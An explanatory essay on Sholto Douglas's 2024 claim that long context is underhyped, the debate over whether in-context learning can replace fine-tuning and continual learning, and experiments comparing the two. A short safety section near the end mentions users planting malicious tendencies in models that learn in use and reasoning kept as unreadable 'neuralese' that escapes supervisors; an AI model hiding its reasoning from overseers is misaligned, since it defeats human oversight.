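# Sholto Douglas's claim that long context is underhyped

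## What Douglas said in March 2024

Sholto Douglas is an AI researcher who helped build Google's Gemini models and later moved to Anthropic. On 28 March 2024 he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast and agreed with its host, Dwarkesh Patel, that people were paying too little attention to long context, a language model's ability to take in several books' worth of text at once. His remarks bear on whether a user can simply give a model material to read when it lacks knowledge of something, such as a company's code or an obscure language, or whether someone has to train it further.

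Patel used the word "underhyped" first. He opened the conversation, whose transcript he published as *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, by remarking that long context "seemed to be underhyped" and that some other news had pushed it aside. Douglas answered, "I think it's really underhyped." He added that until he worked on it, he had not appreciated "how much of a step up in intelligence it was" when a model could get past its onboarding almost instantly.

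Douglas was then at Google DeepMind, so he was praising a feature of his own employer's product. He had been in the field for about a year and a half and worked mainly on inference, which means running a trained model quickly and cheaply. The other guest, Trenton Bricken, worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Long context took up only the first sixteen minutes of the conversation, which Metacast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024) lists at three hours and twelve minutes. Douglas's remark about fine-tuning came more than an hour later, in answer to a different question.

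### The million-token window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average somewhat less than an English word. Its context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the material a user supplies and the model's own output. On 15 February 2024, six weeks before the podcast, Google (2024) announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with an experimental window of one million tokens, up from 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or around seven novels as estimated by Willison (2024), a software developer who wrote about the announcement that day.

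*Our next-generation model*, the announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, at first offered the full window only to a limited group of developers and business customers. It set the standard window at 128,000 tokens and reported tests at up to 10 million. Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, recalled in Google's *What is a long context window?* that the team had originally planned on 128,000 tokens and that he had proposed a million as an ambitious target.

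Neither Patel nor Douglas named the news that had overshadowed Google's announcement. It was probably Sora, OpenAI's system for generating video from written descriptions. OpenAI announced Sora the same day, and Robison (2024), in *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, introduced it as the "next wave of AI disruption". A day later, Nathan Lambert wrote in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context* that Sora had the more captivating demonstration, but that Google's news might do more to change how people use language models.

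### Two places to keep knowledge

Douglas's claims rely on a distinction between knowledge stored in a model's weights and information in its context window. Weights are numbers inside a model that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights to suit a task or a body of data. In-context learning improves the model's performance on a task through material in its context window, without changing the weights, and the improvement is lost when that material is gone.

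He also leaned on a measure called perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) defines it as the inverse geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

$$PPL = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)^{-1/N}$$

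Suppose a model is predicting a line of code four tokens long. It gives three of the tokens a probability of 1/2 each. The other token is the name of a function that some team made up, which the model hasn't seen before, and it gets a probability of 1/512. The product of the four probabilities is 1/4096, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 4096, which is 8. This means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If the team's code base is then added to the context window, where the name appears dozens of times, the name's probability rises to 1/2 and the perplexity drops to 2. This large improvement comes entirely from one name that the model could look up, so it doesn't require the model to have become better at programming.

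### Five statements

Douglas did not define the "onboarding problem". Since his example was a code base, he seems to have meant what a new engineer does in the first weeks: reading unfamiliar code, picking up conventions and learning where things are. His first statement is that a model with a long enough context window gets through this almost at once. When Patel suggested that holding a million tokens in context already made models superhuman in one important sense, Douglas broadly agreed, because it gives them information their users do not have. But new employees also improve through practice and correction, and Douglas did not say whether a model could get the same improvement from reading the files. One test would be to give a model a workplace's documents and compare its work with that of an employee who has been there for some months.

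In his second and most technical statement, Douglas said that a model with a code base in context becomes "dramatically better at predicting the next token", by an amount normally associated with "huge increments in model scale". He pointed to the perplexity graphs in Google's technical paper on Gemini 1.5 but gave no figure.

The direction of the effect was already known by 2024. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open model for writing code, reports a small version of the same measurement. The developers took ten openly licensed repositories for each of a range of programming languages, cut the code into chunks of 8,000 tokens and measured perplexity on the last 1,000 tokens of each chunk. In every language, perplexity was substantially lower when the model was given the preceding 7,000 tokens than when it was given only the preceding 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020)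 had earlier plotted loss, the logarithm of perplexity, against both quantities that Douglas was comparing. Larger models had lower loss, and with model size held fixed, loss also fell as a power law the further into the context a token was.

Douglas added that enough relevant context helps as much as a large increase in model size. That may well be right if perplexity is the only measure. But a larger model predicts every kind of text better, whereas a code base in the context window helps with that code base, and part of the help comes from looking things up, as in the four-token example. Two models with the same perplexity can differ a good deal in what else they can do.

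Douglas's third statement was that one of the tests in the Gemini paper had the model "learn a language in context better than a human expert could", where the human had a couple of months. The language was Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. According to Google's documentation, the model was given a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 extra sentences with their translations. Bricken thought the language obscure enough to be missing from the training data, and Douglas confirmed that the model could not translate it at all without the material, so whatever it could do afterwards came from the context. But "better than a human expert" is a stronger claim than his employer made. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the model translated from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". A learner with the same books is a much lower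 standard than an expert in Kalamang.

Douglas presented his fourth statement as a guess. He wanted to see somebody put a few hundred or a thousand frames of an Atari video game into the window, each labelled with the action the player took, much as one might show a friend how to play. He said the model "might" then be able to play. The infrastructure was still slow for this, but he suspected the approach would work without special preparation. Of the five statements, this one is the furthest from text, and it involves a skill, while knowledge could be enough for the others.

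The fifth came at an hour and twenty-four minutes. Patel had asked whether an AI company of the future would consist of many agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) or of one very large model. Bricken said that separate agents could be small and cheap, and that each could be fine-tuned for its job. Douglas replied that the distinction between small and large models might fade, and that long context also brought "a degree to which fine-tuning might disappear", though he called both things "very important today". He was imagining a future with "infinite context", rather than a million tokens, and a supply of computing power that adjusts to the task.

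A later remark helps to explain why Douglas found this plausible. He said one way to think about a model is that it already has latent capabilities, which fine-tuning merely specialises for a particular use, though he was not sure how true this was. If that is all fine-tuning does, a long enough prompt might do it as well. The argument is much weaker if fine-tuning also adds new abilities.

### What he held back

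About twelve minutes in, Patel proposed that as AI advances, more of the learning will happen while a model is running and less of it in training. Douglas gave context a smaller role. He noted that birds and planes both fly but do it differently, and said context length might be a similar difference, because it gives a model a working memory that people lack but "functionally is not the key thing towards actual reasoning". He did give context some credit for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could adapt to examples in its prompt in a way that GPT-2 could not. He attributed this ability to some mixture of context and scale, and thought a model with a tiny window would never have shown it.

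He was firmer about agents. Patel suggested that they had not caught on because models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks, and asked how far long windows would help. Douglas disputed the premise. The trouble, he said, was "nines of reliability", meaning the step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% success on each part of a job. The arithmetic is unforgiving: an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, while at 99% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. Long tasks need some context, he allowed, but "I don't think that's been the limiting factor up to now". (He revised this in 2025, when he told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that reliability had probably not been the obstacle and named lack of context among the things that were.)

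In 2024 he expected the extra nine of reliability to come from the next increase in model scale. This is in slight tension with his second statement, made five minutes earlier, that context had the same effect as a huge increase in scale. The two are compatible only if context improves predictions about the material in the window more than it improves the reliability of a model's actions.

Douglas also acknowledged that nobody had tested his first statement. Nearly an hour into the conversation, he described a very capable model with a very long window, "onboarded immediately" and sent off to complete parts of a researcher's work. This seemed plausible to him, but he conceded that the field did not yet know, because it had "no great evals" (tests of what a model can do) for such work. The most prominent test at the time was the needle in a haystack, in which an evaluator hides one fact in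 a long text and asks the model to find it. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Patel objected that recalling a single planted fact is not really what people want from a long window. Douglas did not defend the test. He had just said that good long-context tests are hard to make, because the test material has to stay out of the training data.

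### Where the short version goes further

When Patel asked how to explain in-context learning, Douglas mentioned a line of work he liked, which treats it as "basically very similar to gradient descent". Gradient descent is the procedure behind ordinary training, which repeatedly measures the model's error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In the research he was recalling, a model received example points in its context and had to work out the linear relation between them. Its error fell as it would have under gradient descent, with n layers of the network having roughly the same effect as n training steps. Douglas called this "one way of viewing it". This was the closest he came to saying that context can replace training or that in-context learning is training, but he said neither, though a short summary of his position can make it sound that way. Fitting a line to points is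 a very simple task, and a resemblance there does not establish that a million tokens of documents in context prepare a model as well as training on them would.

Bricken went further than Douglas, equating context with fine-tuning more plainly than anyone else in the episode. He said that if a model learns on the fly, even one trained to be harmless becomes in a way "a totally new model", and "you're fine-tuning but in a way where you can't control what's going on". He was warning about safety, since a user might fill the context window with a hundred examples of bad behaviour.

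Douglas's claim began to lose its hedges within days. *Finetuning vs in-context learning* (2024), a blog post of 2 April that disputes the prediction on grounds of cost, quotes him in full but introduces the quotation by saying he speculated that with long context "fine-tuning might disappear", omitting the words "a degree to which". An unhedged version was already circulating before the podcast. On the day of Google's announcement, Riley Goodside, well known for his experiments with prompts, had asked why anyone would fine-tune a model that could read 100,000 examples instead. Lambert concluded in his Interconnects post the next day, "Fine-tuning is no longer needed for capabilities." He added that it would still be cheaper for anyone running a model at scale.

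## The cases for and against letting context replace training

By 2025 the argument over fine-tuning had widened into one over continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its release and retains them between sessions. Employees routinely learn this way. If a context window can hold whatever an employee picks up in the first months of a job, nobody needs to change the model's weights. Otherwise developers have to update the weights while the model is in use, which is hard because new training tends to overwrite what the model already knows. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that it is no easier to avoid in modern language models.

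### Amodei's case for context

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for context in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had suggested that AI advanced so fast in programming because a code base is a written memory, which most other jobs lack. Amodei replied that, if so, a model that reads the code base into its context has everything a person would have had to learn on the job. A new engineer might need six months to understand the code, he said, but "the model just did it in the context". He added that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

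Patel was unsure what to make of such reports. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gain at Anthropic was unmistakable, and estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Neither figure isolates the effect of reading a code base, since a model can read the code thoroughly and still write poor changes to it.

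Amodei also said that reading a million words would take him days or weeks, so a full window "can be days of human learning". At 250 words a minute, the roughly 700,000 words in a million tokens take about 47 hours to read, or six working days. Six months in a job is about 125 working days, which would fill about 20 windows. The code-base example avoids this problem because a new engineer spends much of that time finding things and asking about them, and what they end up knowing may be fairly compact. This is less clear for a job whose lessons nobody has written down.

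Douglas placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and described it as like learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". He did not claim that it does everything training does, but he said that, together with the very broad knowledge a model gets from training, it might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He said he did not know for sure and that there might be gaps. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

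One idea for solving it was a longer window. Patel objected that windows had stayed at about the same size for two years, and that people reported worse results when they filled very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem. To serve a long context, a company has to keep the KV cache (the stored results for every earlier token, which the model uses to write the next one) in its chips' memory, and the cache grows with the context. He suggested that the worse results may appear when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. That would explain some of the degradation, but the remedy is to train on longer texts, and Patel suspected that the same computing power would then cover fewer of them. The two did not pursue the point.

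Patel then asked when he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to two years, "maybe one to three", which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He called this a hunch with about even odds, but was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten years. He described an AI that would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. These are all ways of gathering context, which doesn't obviously require changing the weights.

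### Patel's case against

Patel (2025) had published the opposing case on 2 June 2025, in an essay titled *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short tasks, which take text in and put text out. It bothered him more that the rating stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but all he could do for a model was rewrite its instructions.

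Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practicing. Patel argued that nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. The comparison slightly understates what models can do, because each of his students is a beginner, while a model has already had a great deal of relevant training. A closer comparison might be a professional saxophonist who reads notes about a band before the first rehearsal. Those notes could help a lot, though probably less than a month of playing with the band.

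Patel granted that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and told it so, the next ones were good. The model lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended. He also considered a remedy, compaction, in which the model replaces a long context with a summary so that it can keep working. Claude Code does this, and he found that it often reversed a hard-won optimisation afterwards because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to do even worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

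Patel did not think training a model on each task was a good substitute either. It would usually mean reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. Patel's editors had never needed a purpose-built practice environment for every part of their work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying suppliers for environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argued that they would have little reason to do so if they were close to a system that learns as people do. In February, Amodei answered with an explanation that also fits the spending. He said the companies do not mean to cover every skill but want enough variety for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did once OpenAI trained it on text from across the web.

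Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor with six months' experience. He later put the same test to Amodei, so their forecasts are easy to compare, and they differ by roughly three to five years.

Patel had not changed his mind by August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he wrote that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on text files passed from session to session. Even an endless line of students leaving notes for one another would not produce one who could play at the first attempt. He did acknowledge a drawback to updating weights. He estimated that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company could keep its own updated copy that busy, but an individual's copy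 might run a hundred times less efficiently. Small add-on sets of weights would avoid some of this inefficiency. If they are not enough, context will remain the affordable option for most people, whichever method teaches better.

Patel's best-known ally is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it along the way. He pictured a superintelligence as a very able and eager 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in "5 to 20" years, so between 2030 and 2045. Days later, as The Decoder (2025) reported, he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important"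 would still be missing.

Sutskever's reasons differ from Patel's. He pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though evolution cannot have prepared them for either, and inferred that people are better learners in general than models. If he is right, the problem is how the model learns, so a larger context window would not fix it, and updating the model's weights might not either.

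Steven Byrnes raises a related objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A person who learns a job changes over a very large number of small steps, and Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can pick up that process by imitating its results. A reader replied that the model does not have to do all its learning in one pass through the network, because it can write notes to itself as it goes, such as where to look first the next time a certain kind of bug turns up.

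### Is more scale enough?

Nathan Lambert, who had written in 2024 that fine-tuning was no longer needed for capabilities, thought Patel was asking for the wrong thing. His *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* compared the AI industry to engineers who are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737 and have stopped trying to build a bird. He argued that language models will not learn continually in the way people do, but that systems built on them will, and that if developers keep scaling those systems the result will be "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". His evidence was that models already pick up subtle context very fast and that ChatGPT's memory feature had become much better for him. He expected the more powerful models of the following 18 months to make this start to "appear magical". Better memory for a user's preferences is encouraging, but it still falls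 short of what Patel's editor can do.

An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast makes a stronger version of the case for context. Models need about a million times as much training material as people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. How well the model learns within a session is what matters, and more reinforcement learning has clearly been improving that. On this view, weight updates after release "may simply not be necessary". Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* likewise treats very long context as one approach to continual learning.

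Other critics of Patel defended existing methods without relying on context alone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that people mostly learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Another commenter, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers add a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day. Both men expected much progress from current techniques,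 but partly from changing weights more often, which is nearly the opposite of fine-tuning disappearing.

### How Douglas's view changed

In May 2025 Douglas withdrew his earlier explanation that poor reliability was holding agents back. He told Patel that agents lacked context and also struggled with changes across many files and tasks with unclear scope. This explanation gives context a larger role than his earlier one did. Bricken still blamed reliability. But an agent can lack context even with plenty of room in its window, if nobody has given it the relevant material and it has not found it. Bricken asked Patel whether that might be the problem with his own tools.

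Patel answered that updated instructions are not what makes people better. When he began to say what does, Douglas finished the sentence: "They're updating the weights." Models instead had a text memory, Douglas said, which records what a user wanted and goes back into the prompt. He considered it an open question whether such text would be "totally sufficient", whether developers would need to update the weights for each use, or whether some combination would work best. He said they had so far explored only the text memory.

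Douglas also argued that day that reinforcement learning can give a model new knowledge if developers use enough computing power and the signal of success is clean, as it was for the systems that learned Go and chess. This counts against his tentative suggestion in 2024 that fine-tuning only specialises abilities a model already has. If training can add abilities, a prompt that draws out existing ones cannot fully replace it.

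He also saw why updating weights from everyday use would be awkward. When Claude's suggestion was 90% right, he sometimes closed it and pasted in the part he wanted, which an automatic system might record as a failure. Still, he expected learning on the job to start happening "over the next year or two".

His next forecast was bolder. Amodei had said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Transformer quotes Douglas as predicting that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. The likely episode is *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), released on 19 December 2025, whose show notes list Douglas among the guests giving predictions. In the quoted words, Douglas does not define "satisfying" or say whether the solution would be text, weights or both. Someone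 happy with good notes and a long window could therefore call the forecast correct when Patel would call it wrong.

### Notes that people can read

Which method wins also matters for safety. Bricken saw in 2024 that a model that learns in use is in a way a new model, and this problem is more lasting if the weights change after release. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote to researchers in the field, makes a similar point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single unchanging model. Patel adds that users might plant malicious tendencies in a model that learns from all of them, and that inspecting a model once before release makes little sense if its developer updates it daily. He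 would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

A supervisor can read an agent's notes and delete a bad entry, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights in that way. This is only a partial safeguard, because reading the notes does not show how the model will act on them, and it depends on the memory staying in words. Greenblatt thought that better continual learning might well come from building on in-context learning, perhaps with "neuralese", in which a model keeps its working thoughts as internal numbers. He warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned behaviour.

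### Where the two sides part

Amodei and Patel agree that models learn within a session, and both expect continual learning to arrive eventually. The two camps disagree about how good the learning within a session is. Amodei thinks it is only a little weaker than learning on the job, while Sutskever believes models lack something basic that people have. They also disagree about how much context a model can use. Six months of work would fill many million-token windows, and Patel doubts that models can make good use of windows that long. The third issue is whether the learning lasts. Patel's case depends heavily on this, because he has already granted that a model can pick up his taste in an afternoon. If a window could hold all six months, and the model used all of it well, the work would not have to be summarized, so the reasons for decisions would not be lost in a summary.

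## Do models learn from context as well as from training?

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by giving a model the same material in its context window and through fine-tuning, then comparing the results. In the experiments so far, context usually works about as well as fine-tuning on a small body of data, and often better when the task is to reason from new facts. Context has done much worse than fine-tuning at teaching models to play games. Several results also suggest that a model with thousands of examples in its context mostly finds the relevant ones and copies them. Many of the experiments used models from 2024, so they are better evidence about the systems Douglas was describing than about current ones.

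### One grammar book

The Kalamang test that Douglas cited comes from *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, by Tanzer and colleagues. After reading the material, the model has to translate 50 new short sentences in each direction.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to be cautious about the comparison with a human learner. The learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang, may have kept learning from the test questions. Google also asked the learner to rate the model's translations alongside their own, which could bias the result.

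To find out which part of the book was helping, Aycock and colleagues separated the example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the one in Google's announcement. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a reference translation.

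| System and material | Length in words (approx.) | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini, whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Gemini, the book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemini, the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini, five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Small translation model, fine-tuned on the book's sentence pairs | none in context | 34.2 | 28.6 |

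When the prompt already contained the examples, adding the explanations raised the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and not at all for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary, because the full book contains more of the words in the test. The results with selected examples cast even more doubt on the idea that a long context window taught the model a language. A program looked up the five most similar examples for each word to be translated, which came to about 800 words per prompt. These prompts produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did, and translations into English that were nearly as good.

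The fine-tuned model in the last row has 1.3 billion parameters and took an hour to fine-tune on one graphics chip. It translated into Kalamang almost as well as Gemini did with the whole book, but it was clearly worse at translating into English. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini itself on the same sentences, however, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than when it had them in context. They suspect that Gemini's extensive earlier training in following instructions interfered. So the comparison depends a good deal on which model one trains.

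Grammar did help Gemini in a different test, where it had to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words in the wrong order. Adding a structured list of the language's features to the examples improved its accuracy by up to 3 points over the examples alone and 8 points over the whole book.

### A thousand examples in the prompt

Translation also provides the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning might disappear. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Douglas had been praising, up to 997 translated sentences, either in the prompt (many-shot prompting) or through fine-tuning. From English into Bemba, the score rose from 28.3 with a single example to 47.2 with many-shot prompting and 47.7 with fine-tuning. Into Kurdish, it rose from 39.5 to 44.0 with many-shot prompting and 46.5 with fine-tuning. For a data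 set of this size, Douglas's hedged prediction looks reasonable.

It is less clear how the examples helped. On competition mathematics problems, Agarwal and colleagues found that a prompt full of problems without solutions worked at least as well as one with solutions. Such a prompt probably brought out an ability the model already had, since it cannot have taught the model how to solve anything. This fits Douglas's suggestion that models have latent abilities.

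Another of their tests does look like new learning. They asked the model to label financial news as negative, neutral or positive, but rotated the labels, so that "neutral" meant negative, and so on. With a few examples the model did badly, because the new scheme conflicted with what it had learned in training. With enough examples it became nearly as accurate as with the ordinary labels.

Agarwal and colleagues also found evidence against Douglas's argument from perplexity. They measured the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on correct solutions to test problems and compared it with how many problems the model solved. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the success rate fell once the prompt held more than 125 examples, but the loss did not rise correspondingly. When they used the competition problems as examples for easier school mathematics, the loss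 barely changed while the success rate kept improving.

Their explanation is that a problem has many correct solutions, and the loss measures how well the model predicts one of them. Programmers can also write a working function in many ways, so a large drop in perplexity on a code base is weak evidence that the model will write better code for it. One has to test the model's code to find out whether it is better.

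### Looking things up

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, studied whether a model given many examples works out a general rule or picks out the examples most like the case at hand. They mainly used versions of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks such as sorting messages to a bank into 77 categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised one version's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five data sets.

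They then restricted which examples could influence one another. Normally, a model processes each example using all the earlier ones, which might let it build a rule. Under the restriction, each example could draw only on nearby examples and a fixed block at the start, while the new message could still draw on everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its accuracy on the bank messages. If it had been combining all the examples into a rule, its accuracy should have fallen further.

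A search program that finds similar examples for each message could provide much of the same benefit. With examples chosen this way, the original Llama 2 reached 93.2% on the bank messages, with a window of only 4,000 tokens. A version with an 80,000-token window and randomly chosen examples peaked at 88.1%. These are small models doing simple classification. Employers often want the nearest precedent copied, but a new employee also has to handle cases with no close precedent.

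Whether context beat fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. With relatively few examples, putting them in context generally worked better than a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. On most of the data sets, though, the best result came from full fine-tuning on far more examples than the context window could hold.

### Reading a fact and training on it

Context has a clearer advantage when a model needs to draw conclusions from something new. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in context, and asked questions whose answers followed from them. In one data set, the model was told that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" and then had to name the film's director. It was almost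 always right with the whole data set in context, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it chose other names that had come at the end of sentences in its training data. It had learned which words tend to follow which, but this did not let it use the fact in reverse. There was a similar gap in simple logic. The model was much better at concluding that all troff are yomp when the premises, that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, were in its context rather than its training data.

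The gap between context and fine-tuning narrowed when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Context still did better overall, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles. A company's documents are probably more like these articles than like a list of unconnected celebrities, so the first result may overstate the advantage of context in the workplace.

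Lampinen and colleagues also used context to improve fine-tuning. They put the training data in a model's context, had the model write out what followed from it, and added those inferences to the data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as learning from context, and in many cases better. This takes more computing power during training, but afterwards the model can answer without the documents in its context. The experiments used one fairly small model and mostly nonsense words, which may have made the in-context task harder than real words would have.

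### Playing from examples

Douglas guessed that a model might learn an Atari game from labelled frames. Nine months later, his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a very similar experiment. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 512 complete episodes of expert play, in contexts of up to a million tokens, then had them play from a new starting position. The prompt did not explain the rules.

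The Atari game was Phoenix, in which the player shoots at enemies, and each episode lasted 100 steps, or about six seconds. No model beat a player that pressed buttons at random. Most improved slightly after one demonstration, but the Gemini models, the only ones that could fit more demonstrations, didn't improve further with them. The models tended to repeat the same action, and in Phoenix holding down the fire button releases only one shot. In chess, the models nearly always lost to a deliberately weakened version of the program Stockfish, however many expert games they had seen.

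Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, did reach expert level at tic-tac-toe after 256 demonstrations, and the Gemini models steadily improved at finding their way across a small grid when the prompt gave positions as coordinates. Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow a demonstration by having them replay the exact episode in the prompt. All but o1-mini did this well. It seems the models could copy an expert's moves but struggled once the game departed from the example, as one would expect if they were mainly looking things up in the prompt.

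This result counts against Douglas's guess, but it concerns models from 2024, and Ruoss and colleagues say a better prompt might have raised the scores. In a newer test from Epoch AI, a model plays a board game eight times to learn from its own play, then twice for a score, and the better score counts. Most models compact their context at 250,000 tokens, so their scores also depend on how good their summaries are. Since September 2026, Epoch has analysed its experiments on learning between games internally and no longer publishes them as charts. The headline score alone cannot separate what a model learned in the first eight games from how well it would have played without them.

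### Is attention a kind of training?

Douglas liked the view that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, and one can check this by hand in a very simple case. The check involves attention, the part of the model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Attention compares the current token with each earlier token, weights the earlier token's information by how well the two match, and adds up the results.

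Suppose the context contains two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict y when x is 3. Both points lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent would start from a slope w of 0 and change it to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

$$w = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$$

and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. Attention can get there without working out a slope. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, which gives weights of 3 and 6, and applies them to the earlier y values, scaled by 0.1:

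$$3 \times 0.2 + 6 \times 0.4 = 3$$

The answers agree because they are the same sum with its terms grouped differently. A second layer of attention can act as a second step, which raises the slope to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 6.

The match is exact only for a simplified form of attention, and the evidence for it came from small models trained on problems of this kind. A large language model trained on text may do something else. Bertsch and colleagues note that von Oswald and colleagues proposed the gradient-descent view in 2023, that Deutch and colleagues disputed it in 2024, and that most research on the mechanism has used simple tasks with fewer than ten examples. According to Lampinen and colleagues, in-context learning can approximate gradient descent where that is the best strategy, but its behaviour also varies with the size of the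 model and the diversity of the data.

The Daphne Barrington experiment is a further reason for doubt. After ordinary gradient descent on those sentences, the model could not reverse them, but when it read them in context, it could do so almost perfectly. Attention was therefore not acting as a faster version of fine-tuning in that experiment.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a hidden training step. Training text comes from many different sources, and a model can predict the next token better if it uses earlier tokens to infer what kind of source the text comes from. The model's loss should therefore fall as the context grows, and they confirmed this on artificial data. They also argue that how well a model learns a task in context depends on the mix of tasks in its training. If they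 are right, the falling perplexity that impressed Douglas should be expected of any model trained this way, and context may help less with a job unlike anything in the training data.

### New material in 2026

A more recent benchmark, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the onboarding that Douglas had in mind. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that a model could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a made-up product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The inputs average only about 10,400 tokens, so a lack of space in the context window does not explain the low scores.

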